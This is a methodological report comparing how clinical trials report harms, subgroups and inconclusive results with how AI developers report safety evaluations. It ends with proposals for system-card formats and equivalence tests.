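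A count of zero also means little if the researchers looked in the wrong way. Heparin, another anti-clotting drug, can cause a dangerous blood disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. One trial checked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery. The trial would be almost equally likely to find no cases whether or not heparin later caused many, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Junqueira and colleagues want researchers who did not look for harms systematically to warn readers that poor monitoring is not evidence that a treatment has no harms. They also advise against calling a treatment "safe", because the word can suggest that it has none.

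Neither standard requires researchers to state what level of harm would be unacceptable or how large a harm the trial could have detected. CONSORT asks for a sample size calculation, but trials usually base it on the main benefit. The extension quotes a progesterone trial as an example of how to acknowledge limitations. The trial found no increase in congenital abnormalities but "was not powered for such rare outcomes". This wording is much better than "no significant increase", but readers still need a confidence interval to see how many extra abnormalities the drug might cause.

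### Whether practice improved

Compliance with the 2004 extension has been poor. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) combined seven reviews that had checked almost 800 trials against the extension. The share of trials that properly defined adverse events ranged from 0% in a review of hypertension trials to 59% in a review of trials from five leading general journals. The range was even wider for the share that properly reported how researchers collected the data. These differences partly reflect how strictly each review graded the trials, so there is no meaningful overall figure.

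Junqueira and colleagues drew on a later overview of 13 reviews covering 522 trials. Compliance with individual items ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting was only slightly better in trials published after 2004 than in earlier ones. That improvement may have had other causes, since researchers and journals were paying more attention to harms in general.

More recent trials look little better. Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Inadequate Reporting of Harm From Randomized Clinical Trials in Top Medical Publications*, examined 175 placebo-controlled drug trials published in 2022 and 2023. None cited the 2004 extension, and 71% did not mention how researchers collected data on patients' symptoms. In 86%, researchers analyzed harms using only descriptive statistics, such as counts and percentages. This suggests that researchers now run fewer of the underpowered tests that Phillips and colleagues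 criticized, though the two reviews selected and classified trials differently. But omitting a P value helps readers only if researchers report an interval instead.

It is too early to judge the 2022 revision. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials against it and found a median compliance of 50%, with none above 70%. But most of those trials came out years before the revision, so the results show how far practice had to improve, not whether the new standard works.

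Trials may have reported harms poorly partly because the CONSORT harms extension was a separate document. More than 500 journals endorse the main CONSORT checklist, but only a small fraction of them endorse its extensions. Phillips and colleagues found that nearly 80% of trials reported how many patients had withdrawn, which the main checklist covers, but only 35% of those trials reported how many withdrew because of adverse events. Moving items on harms into the main checklist, as the 2025 edition does, therefore seems more promising than publishing another extension.

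Reporting is worst for treatments that people assume to be harmless. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 249 trials of exercise for back pain, only 12 of which measured adverse events systematically. In another review, of psychological treatments for back pain, about a fifth of 97 trials reported on adverse events, and most of those reported that there had been none. But in a trial of paracetamol for back pain, about 20% of patients on placebo reported an adverse event. If that rate is typical, a trial that properly questioned 50 people would record no events only about once in 70,000 times. Reports of no adverse events therefore suggest that the researchers did not look for them properly.

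Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with software in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of 37 studies of self-guided mental health programs for young people. Only 12 studies described how the researchers had assessed adverse events, and only eight reported any adverse event results. One study that did neither gave young adults with depression a week of therapy from an AI chatbot.

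### Aspirin and star signs

Clinical trials also split their results by subgroup, and the best-known warning about this comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988. It enrolled 17,187 patients and gave half of them aspirin daily for a month, according to the summary in *Early or First Aid Administration Versus Late or In-hospital Administration of Aspirin*. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the others had died of heart attacks or other vascular causes. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be.

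| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All others | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |

Aspirin seemed to do slightly more harm than good in Geminis and Libras, while its benefit for everyone else was highly significant. Nobody thinks doctors should withhold aspirin from Geminis, but if the same rows had been labeled "over 70" and "under 70", many readers would have believed the drug didn't work in older people.

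Comparing the P values of the two rows is the wrong way to look for a difference between them. An interaction test instead estimates the treatment's effect in each subgroup, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. This requires a lot of data. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of them on the drug, and individual outcomes have a variance of σ². Then:

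variance of the overall effect = 4σ²/N

Each of two equal subgroups has N/2 patients, so the variance of its effect is 8σ²/N. When we subtract two independent estimates, their variances add:

variance of the interaction = 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

When two subgroups are equal in size, the estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the main effect. A trial therefore needs about four times as many patients to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, a rule of thumb that *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* also cites. A trial with 80% power to detect the main effect has only about 29% power to detect such an interaction. If one subgroup contains just 10% of the patients, the trial needs about 11 times as many patients as it would to detect the main effect. Very large interactions require fewer patients, and *Subgroup analyses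 in confirmatory clinical trials* points out that a trial large enough to detect the main effect is generally large enough to detect an interaction twice that size. The same article warns that a non-significant interaction test in an ordinary trial can give a "false sense of consistency".

An interaction test alone would not have prevented the misleading star-sign result in ISIS-2. Applied to those figures, it gives a P value of about 0.002, which looks like strong evidence that aspirin works differently in Geminis and Libras. But the researchers picked this pair of signs from 66 possible pairs after seeing the results, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons raises the P value to about 0.1. This is why CONSORT 2025 requires researchers to separate planned subgroup analyses from those they thought of later. Hopewell and colleagues also want them to report how many subgroups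 they examined.

Such a mistake led to another unsuccessful trial of the stroke drug clomethiazole. The first large trial found no overall benefit but a significant one in 545 patients with a severe type of stroke, while the other 808 patients seemed to do slightly worse. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* argues that running another trial on that basis was questionable because nobody could explain why the drug should help one group and harm the other. Researchers ran one anyway, in patients with major strokes, and found no benefit.

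### A non-significant subgroup is not a failed treatment

*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* states that a non-significant result in a subgroup does not show that the treatments are equivalent there. If a drug works equally well in everyone and the trial has 80% power overall, the power in a subgroup with half the patients is about 51%, so there is a roughly even chance that the drug will come out significant in one half and not in the other. In a subgroup with 10% of the patients, the power is about 14%, so the most likely result is "not significant" even though the drug helps those patients as much as anyone else.

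Splitting data into subgroups can make an effect seem to disappear. *Aspirin for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, a meta-analysis of trials in people without heart disease, found that aspirin reduced heart attacks overall. The risk ratio was 0.76 (interval 0.57 to 1.01) in men and 1.03 (0.84 to 1.25) in women, so neither subgroup result was significant. The researchers attributed this to a lack of power. The estimate for men still suggests a benefit, and the data for women are compatible with a reduction of up to 16%, so the question remains open for them.

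Treating a nonsignificant subgroup result as evidence of no effect is a more serious mistake for harms, because it makes a drug look safe. If a drug raises the risk of bleeding significantly overall but not among patients over 80, the trial probably had too few patients in that age group to detect the increase, so the result doesn't show that the drug is harmless for them. The overall estimate is usually a better starting point for judging their risk than the subgroup's P value.

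But ISIS-2 doesn't justify ignoring subgroups. The star-sign example is convincing because we know that star signs don't change how aspirin works. The researchers could therefore use the overall result as the best estimate for every sign, which amounts to complete pooling. Age or kidney function, by contrast, can change how a drug works, just as an AI model's refusals can be weaker in one language. *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* reports a trial of aspirin in healthy older people. Among participants aged 85 or over, 14 had an ischemic stroke on aspirin and 24 on placebo. The paper discounts this apparent benefit because the numbers were small and the interaction test gave a P value of 0.15. That was reasonable, but it leaves the effect in the very old uncertain.

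Researchers have been slow to adopt interaction tests. Surveys cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* found that 13% of trials used one in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000 to 2003 and 27% in 2005 and 2006. The surveys covered different kinds of trials, so these figures don't show a trend, but fewer than half the trials in each survey used the test. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* (Whitlock, Eder and colleagues, 2017) checked ten organizations that write medical guidelines or set standards for reviews and found that none had a complete method for handling subgroups.

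### Formats that name the gap

Drug regulators have gone further than journals by requiring companies to list missing evidence separately. In the European Union, a company that applies to sell a new drug must submit a risk management plan, which lists the drug's important known risks, its important suspected risks and "missing information". This last category covers uses and groups of patients for which too little is known to tell whether the drug's safety differs from what the trials found. The first plan for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine listed use in pregnancy, use in frail patients with other illnesses, and long-term safety as missing information. The trial behind the approval had more than 40,000 participants, but it enrolled no pregnant women and so could not establish whether the vaccine was safe in pregnancy.

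The heading is useful because the company must also describe how it will monitor the drug and which further studies it will run, and it updates the list as results come in. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, a group left out of the trials goes on the list only if there is a scientific reason to think the drug's safety might differ in that group. This keeps the list short, but a reader who doesn't find a group on it can't tell whether the trials included enough of its members or whether the company saw no reason for concern.

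In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has published Drug Trials Snapshots for newly approved drugs since 2015. Each one shows how many people of each sex, race and age group took part in the main trials, and describes whether the drug's benefits and side effects differed between these groups. When a group was too small, the agency states that it could not determine whether there was a difference. This is the explicit label from the first section, in language patients can understand. Adding a range would make it more informative, because "could not be determined" covers both a group of five people and a group that was almost large enough.

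### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluations, like drug trials, look for many possible harms with a test large enough to assess only a few, and in both the developer often decides which results to publish. The CONSORT items on zeros, omissions, pooling and methods of detection could apply to a system card almost unchanged. But the record of the 2004 extension suggests that AI developers would often ignore a voluntary checklist, especially one published separately from the rules they already follow.

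The largest difference between clinical trials and AI evaluations is how hard it is to collect more data. A trial that needs four times as many patients to study an interaction may take years and many millions of dollars, so an inconclusive subgroup is often unavoidable. An AI developer comparing failure rates in two languages can usually send another thousand prompts in each within a day. When an automated test is inconclusive only because it was small, the developer should normally run more of it instead of just reporting the result as inconclusive. This doesn't apply to uplift trials, which need human participants and so face the same limits as clinical trials. Repeating the same few questions also helps little, because the effective sample size hardly grows.

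Medical evidence stays relevant longer than evidence about AI models. Aspirin is the same molecule today as it was in 1988, so researchers can combine trials from different decades, and a regulator can wait several years for a study to fill a gap in the data. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after judging the risks of Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a three-year follow-up study would describe a model that few people still use. Results from an older model are still relevant if the new one is similar, but someone has to show that the two are similar.

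Publishing the finding that 1% of patients react badly to a drug also won't make similar patients react badly more often. Attackers, however, learn from published results, and one who finds a new jailbreak can share it with thousands of others in a day. The upper bound on the failure rate from a red-team test then no longer applies to the attacks the model faces, however many prompts the test included. AI developers therefore have a reason, which drug companies lack, to withhold some details of successful attacks, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of attempts or the overall failure rate.

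Finally, many AI evaluations have no comparison group. In a drug trial, the placebo group shows how many adverse events would have happened without the drug. It also provides a check on the monitoring, because if nobody on placebo reports even a headache, the researchers probably weren't asking about symptoms. Without a comparison group, a red-team test can still show that a model wrote a harmful answer, but it can't show how much that answer adds to what people could find online. If the test finds no harmful answers, there are also no background events to confirm that the testers would have noticed one, so they need a positive control, a case where the problem is known to be present.

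## How readers take missing and inconclusive results

Researchers can follow every reporting standard and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have run experiments on how people interpret missing or inconclusive results, though almost none of these experiments were about AI.

### Negative wording

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, asked researchers to read a short summary of an invented study in which patients lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis in group A and 7.5 months in group B. Some participants saw a P value below 0.05 and others saw one of 0.27. They then chose the most accurate description of the results from options that referred only to the people in the study. Group A's average is higher whatever the P value, but participants who saw 0.27 were much less likely to choose that answer. The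 participants included authors from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and members of the editorial board of *Psychological Science*.

One objection is that this was a trick question, because anyone who sees a P value will assume the question is about significance. McShane and Gal replied that this was their point, since the P value had distracted experts from a difference they could read off the page. The objection applies less to their other experiments. When they asked about future patients, researchers again judged by whether the P value was below 0.05. When they asked researchers to choose a treatment, the effect was weaker but still there. Undergraduates without statistical training made fewer of these errors, according to a passage quoted in a linguist's blog post, *A weapon of math destruction* (2017).

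*Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (McShane and Gal, 2017) found that statisticians also treated a nonsignificant difference as no difference. The study asked them to consider a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and to say which drug they would take to maximize their chance of recovery. Because the question was only about recovery, drug A is the best choice at any P value, although a commenter on Gelman's (2017) post about the paper objected that a real patient would also care about side effects and price. If a reader has no prior opinion and the estimate follows a bell curve, the chance that the drug with the better result really is better is 1 − P/2. At a P value of 0.20, which most researchers would call "no significant difference", that chance is 90%.

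Researchers make the same mistake in print. *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) reports that about half of 791 articles surveyed across five journals wrongly took a non-significant result to mean no effect. More than 800 scientists signed its call to stop doing this. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 that mentioned a non-significant result in their discussion sections. It estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles made the error. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect was real and the study had missed it.

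The figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Murphy and colleagues counted soft wording, such as "the groups were similar", and when an article had several relevant statements, they chose the most revealing one. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that only 18 of 63 interpretations in abstracts (29%) claimed there was no effect. It classed "these results suggest capuchin monkeys do not engage in indirect reciprocity" as suitably cautious, though a stricter coder might have counted that as a claim of no effect.

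Articles often word a finding more definitely in the conclusion than in the results. ACTA (2026), an Australian alliance of clinical trial researchers, gives the example of a trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in patients on ventilators. Patients on the drug had 12.6 ventilator-free days and those on placebo had 11.5 (P = 0.21). The trial's article reported "no significant difference" in its results but concluded that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes". The P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 fewer ventilator-free days to 2.8 more. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell that the drug might have added nearly three days off the ventilator.

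### Omission

Economists have an argument that leaving out a result should not fool anyone. Suppose products have safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and a company can publish its score or stay silent but cannot lie. If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect an average score of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. Only companies with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, so buyers would expect a silent company to have a 2. Companies with a 3 would now publish, lowering the expected score of a silent company to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would publish too. Only companies with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so buyers should treat silence as a 1. Grossman, Hart and Milgrom worked out this argument, which economists call unraveling, in 1980 and 1981.

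Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts for the first steps. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so the process the theory describes stopped early. Senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average, so senders had good reason to expect to benefit from withholding bad news.

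In the example above, suppose buyers assume that a silent company scores 2.5. Companies that score 1 or 2 then do better by staying silent. Their average is 1.5, so buyers overrate them by a full point on average, and nothing in the market corrects the mistake.

Receivers in the experiments did better when they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports rarely get any, because nobody shows them afterwards what an omitted row would have contained. A VoxEU article on the experiments concluded that policymakers should help consumers understand what silence means.

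The receivers in the game knew that the sender had kept something back, but readers of a system card may not know that a threat category exists, let alone that it is missing. Consumer psychologists use the term omission neglect for the tendency to judge a product by the information provided and overlook what is absent. Similarly, someone who reads a table with nine rows may judge the model by those nine alone. The game therefore probably understates the problem for readers who have no list of what the developer should have tested.

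The unraveling argument also assumes that the company knows its own score, whereas an AI developer may have left out a category because it never ran the test. Suppose 20% of threat categories are dangerous, and a developer tests 60% of all categories, chosen without regard to danger. It publishes every safe result and hides every dangerous one. The missing rows then consist of the untested 40% and the 12% that it tested and found dangerous:

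chance that a missing category is dangerous = (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.20 ÷ 0.52 = 38%

If the developer tests 95% of categories, the figure rises to 83%. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of a missing result the more likely it is that the developer ran the test. For example, a missing result from a cheap automated test of Hindi prompts is more suspicious than one from an uplift trial. If the developer omits only categories with too little data, regardless of the results, a gap isn't evidence of danger and the figure stays at 20%.

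### "Insufficient evidence" labels

Medical panels have labeled inconclusive evidence for decades. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on screening and prevention, issues an "I statement" when it cannot tell whether a service does more good than harm. In a typical I statement, it calls the evidence on using an ECG to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, "insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms" (*U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*).

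The wording is clear, but doctors found it hard to use. USPSTF reports that clinicians' frustration and concern about the number of I statements led it to hold a workshop in 2005 on how to meet their needs better. A doctor has to decide whether to screen a patient, and a statement that the evidence is insufficient doesn't help with that decision.

Specialists also misread such labels. A sister panel on public health programs issues similar findings, which researchers and other important users often misunderstand, according to Ellis in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. The response was to write user guides and interview researchers and grant funders at the National Institutes of Health about the findings.

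Readers who treat "insufficient evidence" as "no" can miss a service worth having. Between 2010 and 2019, the task force replaced 11 I statements with definite recommendations, and nine of those became B grades, meaning that it now recommends the service. The change took an average of 8.4 years. These 11 are not a representative sample, because services that nobody studied further kept their I statements.

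The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has a similar category, Group 3, for substances that are "not classifiable" as causing cancer in humans. The agency warns that this is not a finding of safety. But in 2019 IARC abolished its separate group for substances that probably don't cause cancer, so Group 3 can include both barely studied substances and well-studied ones that show no sign of causing it. A reader who sees only "Group 3" can't tell which kind a substance is. No one seems to have tested experimentally what the public takes the label to mean.

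Patients can be puzzled to see inconclusive results published. *Evidence-based health information from the users' perspective* reports that test readers of German health information reacted to weak evidence with responses ranging from incomprehension to mistrust. One reader, who found unconvincing results from a small number of participants, asked, "Why are these results shown here?" Developers who publish an inconclusive row should expect the same question and explain beside the row why it is included.

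The best experiment on labels is by Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*. They randomly assigned 1,227 adults in the United States and Norway to read one of six summaries of a real trial on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The summaries described the certainty of the evidence in plain language, in the standard phrases of GRADE (a system for rating medical evidence) or not at all. Three of the six also included a margin of error. These are the results for the three without a margin of error.

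| Correct answers | No description | Plain language | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure we can be of the benefit, US | 21% | 37% | 33% |
| How sure we can be of the benefit, Norway | 42% | 53% | 42% |
| Not enough is known to be sure, US | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| Not enough is known to be sure, Norway | 81% | 82% | 79% |

Plain language helped, but most Americans who read it still misjudged how certain the benefit was. The Norwegians had little room to improve on the last question, since four-fifths got it right without plain language. Holst and colleagues excluded a quarter of the American participants after assigning them to groups, for reasons such as rushing or failing attention checks, so people who skim may do worse than the results in the table.

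The results are less encouraging for harms, which are what a safety report is about. Only 14% of Norwegians and 31% of Americans correctly understood how uncertain the evidence on harms was. Holst and colleagues, who specialize in communicating uncertainty, report "no difference" between the wordings on this question. But the odds ratio for GRADE against no description was 1.23, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.78. The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement, and concluding "no difference" mistakes a lack of evidence for an effect for evidence that there is none.

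It is also unclear whether the plain wording made readers more accurate or only more doubtful. All six summaries described the same weak evidence, so readers who became more skeptical in general would have scored better on whether enough was known. To distinguish the two effects, Holst and colleagues would have needed a version with strong evidence, for which doubt was the wrong answer.

### Numbers and ranges

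*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that stating uncertainty about a number only slightly reduced people's trust in the number and its source. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read facts about topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw one perceived the number as less certain. Most of the loss of trust came from verbal statements, and numerical ranges did little damage. The experiments tested the assumption that the public loses trust in people who admit uncertainty, which experts and journalists have long held, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*.

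The finding has held up outside Britain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an international experiment with 10,519 people during the pandemic. Giving a numerical range with COVID-19 statistics lowered trust in the numbers slightly, if at all, and had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

This removes one excuse for leaving out intervals, but readers who trust a range may still misunderstand it. In the experiment by Holst and colleagues, participants who saw the margin of error chose which of four statements best matched it. About 27%, not much better than guessing, chose the correct one, which was that glasses may reduce the chance of infection a little but might increase it a little. Only 2% chose that statement without seeing the margin of error, so the range did change some readers' conclusions.

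Adding a margin of error also made the plain-language label less effective. Among readers of the plain description, the share who correctly judged how certain the benefit was fell from 37% to 28% for Americans and from 53% to 37% for Norwegians when the summary included a margin. More people chose "very unsure" instead of the more moderate correct answer. In a safety report, too much doubt about an inconclusive result is a smaller mistake than too little. Excess doubt becomes a problem if readers are equally doubtful about well-supported results, because a developer would then gain nothing from running a larger test.

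In Norway, readers also found summaries less trustworthy when they combined a margin of error with either the plain or the GRADE wording. This may be because the evidence was weak. The range for the glasses included both benefit and harm, whereas an official immigration figure is still usable with a range around it. An interval from 0.05% to 10.65% is more like the range for the glasses because it includes values on both sides of a 5% threshold, so developers shouldn't assume that reporting it will reduce trust as little as van der Bles and colleagues found.

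### Regulators and journalists

The participants in these studies were mostly researchers, laboratory volunteers and members of online panels, while system cards matter most to officials, journalists and companies that buy AI models. McShane and Gal's results probably apply to a regulator's technical staff, who learned statistics from the same textbooks. The error may be smaller in practice, since it shrank when researchers had to make a choice instead of describing data. But an official who is used to asking "was it significant?" could still approve a model based on a small test.

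It is less clear whether the results for the public apply to officials. About half of the participants in Holst and colleagues' experiment missed at least one of three basic numeracy questions. The researchers found no credible evidence that the wording affected more numerate people differently, but each group was small, so a considerable difference is possible. Officials also have time to read footnotes and can ask the developer for the missing counts, while participants given a short text can do neither.

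Regulators may learn to distrust missing results more easily than ordinary readers do. An agency that can demand withheld results gets the kind of feedback that helped receivers in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. After finding bad results behind a few missing rows, officials would know that such gaps tend to hide them.

Journalists seem to make the same error as researchers, but under a different pressure, because a headline has little room for "inconclusive". Several outlets reported an inconclusive result from OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial as reassuring. This evidence is limited to a handful of articles about one trial, and some of the reporters were following OpenAI's own summary.

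Experienced readers may also interpret an inconclusive result whichever way suits them. *Exploring the uptake and framing of research evidence on universal screening* traced how later papers and policy documents used a large trial that had found neither benefit nor harm from screening women for partner violence. Some supporters of screening cited the trial's limitations to dismiss the lack of benefit, but ignored them when citing the lack of harm. Better wording would probably not have stopped them. An AI company and its critics have similar reasons to interpret an inconclusive result differently, and a threshold fixed in advance would make that harder for both sides.

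### An experiment with system cards

No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret inconclusive results in AI system cards or safety labels. A simple experiment could have participants read a short card for the invented chatbot from the first section, with the 5% threshold applied to manipulation alone. Some cards would report 20 failures in 1,000 manipulation prompts, which is enough data to conclude that the rate is below the threshold. Others would report one failure in 50, which is inconclusive.

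The cards would present each result as a reassuring negative, an explicit label, a range, or a label with a range. A fifth version would leave manipulation out, and a sixth would pool it with other categories. Participants would say whether the manipulation rate is below 5%, above 5% or not known, and whether they would allow the release. The best presentation is the one that most often leads people to answer "below" for the large test and "not known" for the small one. The experiment needs the large test because, without it, a wording that makes everyone answer "not known" would appear to work very well.

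If the reassuring negative appears without the counts, it is bound to score poorly on this measure, because its wording would be the same for both tests. The experiment would then show only which way readers err.

If the best wording raised correct answers from 21% to 37%, as plain language did in the United States, researchers would need about 125 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For the smaller gain in Norway, they would need about 380 per version, or 3,800 for all ten. Online panels can supply that many members of the public but not that many regulators, so each regulator would have to read several cards, in random order, to let researchers compare that person's answers across versions. Journalists could write a headline for each card, and raters who hadn't seen the card would judge whether the headline presents the model as safe, dangerous or undecided.

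Researchers should also decide beforehand the largest difference between two wordings that they would ignore. An equivalence test would need about 1,700 people per wording to show that two wordings differ by less than five percentage points. With 380 per wording, a finding of "no significant difference" between a label and a range would be inconclusive.

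## A reporting format that separates undecided from safe

Researchers and public agencies have already proposed most of what a developer needs in order to report weak results clearly. Their proposals give more guidance on how to describe the tests than on what to conclude when a category has too little data or none.

### What existing proposals supply

The most detailed proposal for clean results is Kaur's template, which a developer fills in once for each harm category and model. Its 22 fields include the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, the upper bound, the smallest effect the test was planned to detect, and how often the same procedure catches a model known to be dangerous. Developers already have most of these figures but rarely publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator. In the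 last field, the developer states whether the harm is probably too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect. If it is, the developer should also state that clean tests cannot show the category to be safe, and name the other evidence it relies on.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes a card short enough that developers will fill it in and users will read it, so developers report whatever evaluations they have run and need not be complete. The sample card for the language model OLMo 2 gives a single safety score of 80.6, without an interval, for six datasets combined. The card doesn't show whether the model did badly on one of the six, or which risks the developer never tested.

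*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, is the best source on thresholds. The team refined its 28 criteria with feedback from 23 experts. For full marks, a developer has to state the number of questions and runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the scores that would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. It also has to state whether it set those scores before the test and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind gave no such threshold scores with its cyber verdict on Gemini 3 Pro.

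STREAM still allows a developer to compare a bare score with a threshold. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. Another invented test has 48 questions. A model that got 28 right would score 58%, which is below the 60% threshold, but the 95% interval would run from 44% to 71%. If the developer compared that interval with the threshold instead, the result would be undecided. STREAM also grades only the evaluations that a report contains, so leaving one out doesn't lower the report's grade.

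An interval is only useful if readers know what it describes. Suppose a tester runs the same 60 prompts 50 times each. From the 3,000 answers, the tester can estimate precisely how often the model fails on those prompts, but much less precisely how often it would fail on similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Safety verdicts nearly always need generalized accuracy, because users will send prompts that were not in the test.

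NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. In data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simpler ones did. The added precision depends on further assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. If a category passes only with the mixed model, the developer should also report the interval from the simpler method, and should count the pass only if it chose the mixed model before the test.

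*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the document adds, the overlap between their intervals might mean that there is statistically "no reason to believe one is better than the other". That goes too far, because if the two scores are independent and a reader has no prior opinion, there is about a 79% chance that the second model is better.

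*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators also state when a result becomes obsolete, for example after substantial further training or a change in how people use the model, and whether they will repeat the test. An audit card also covers who the evaluators were, who chose and paid them, and what access they had. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 gave even minimal information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

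### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

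A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in its assessments. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the release or adding safeguards, and assess the risks again. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, and an undecided test result cannot by itself establish that a risk is acceptable, though a developer could still reach that conclusion from other evidence.

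The Code is less demanding about how developers express uncertainty. They must send the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. But the explicit duty to explain uncertainties concerns how people will use the model and build it into other systems. A risk estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". The glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, mentions large enough samples and statistical power only as examples of ways to show that a test is sound. Neither the glossary's definition nor the rules on model reports mention confidence intervals.

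The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. From this, it concludes only that developers should consider trends in AI adoption and research when they identify risks.

The public sees less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A developer could therefore comply with the Code while telling its customers that a risk is "acceptable" but not that the main test was too small to support a conclusion.

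### How an equivalence test works

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that there is an important difference, so a developer has to collect enough data to reject that assumption.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot fails about equally often in English and Hindi. It first decides how large a difference would matter, say two percentage points in either direction. It then tests 2,000 prompts in each language and finds failure rates of 2.0% in English and 2.5% in Hindi. The difference is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.47 points.

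The developer now runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The first asks whether the data are compatible with Hindi being worse by two points or more:

z = (0.5 − 2) ÷ 0.47 = −3.2, so P = 0.0007

The second asks whether they are compatible with Hindi being better by two points or more:

z = (0.5 + 2) ÷ 0.47 = 5.3, so P < 0.0001

Both P values are below 0.05, so the developer can reject both possibilities and claim that the rates differ by less than two points. Equivalently, the developer can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the limits. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error. The developer doesn't need to correct for running two tests, since Hindi can't be both two points worse and two points better.

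The next table shows the same two failure rates with different numbers of prompts.

| Prompts per language | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.9 to 2.9 points | Not significant (P = 0.74) | Undecided |
| 2,000 | −0.3 to 1.3 points | Not significant (P = 0.29) | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 0.3 to 0.7 points | Significant (P < 0.001) | Equivalent |

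The ordinary test gives its highest P value with 200 prompts. Many people would read that as the best evidence of equality, although the data could not rule out a gap of nearly three points. With 20,000 prompts, the developer can show that there is a difference and that it is too small to matter.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for uplift trials without a significant result, using limits that researchers set beforehand to reflect a policy concern. For most safety questions only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a safety concern. For example, the laboratory trial of novices is reassuring if the limit is a fivefold increase, but undecided if the limit is a doubling.

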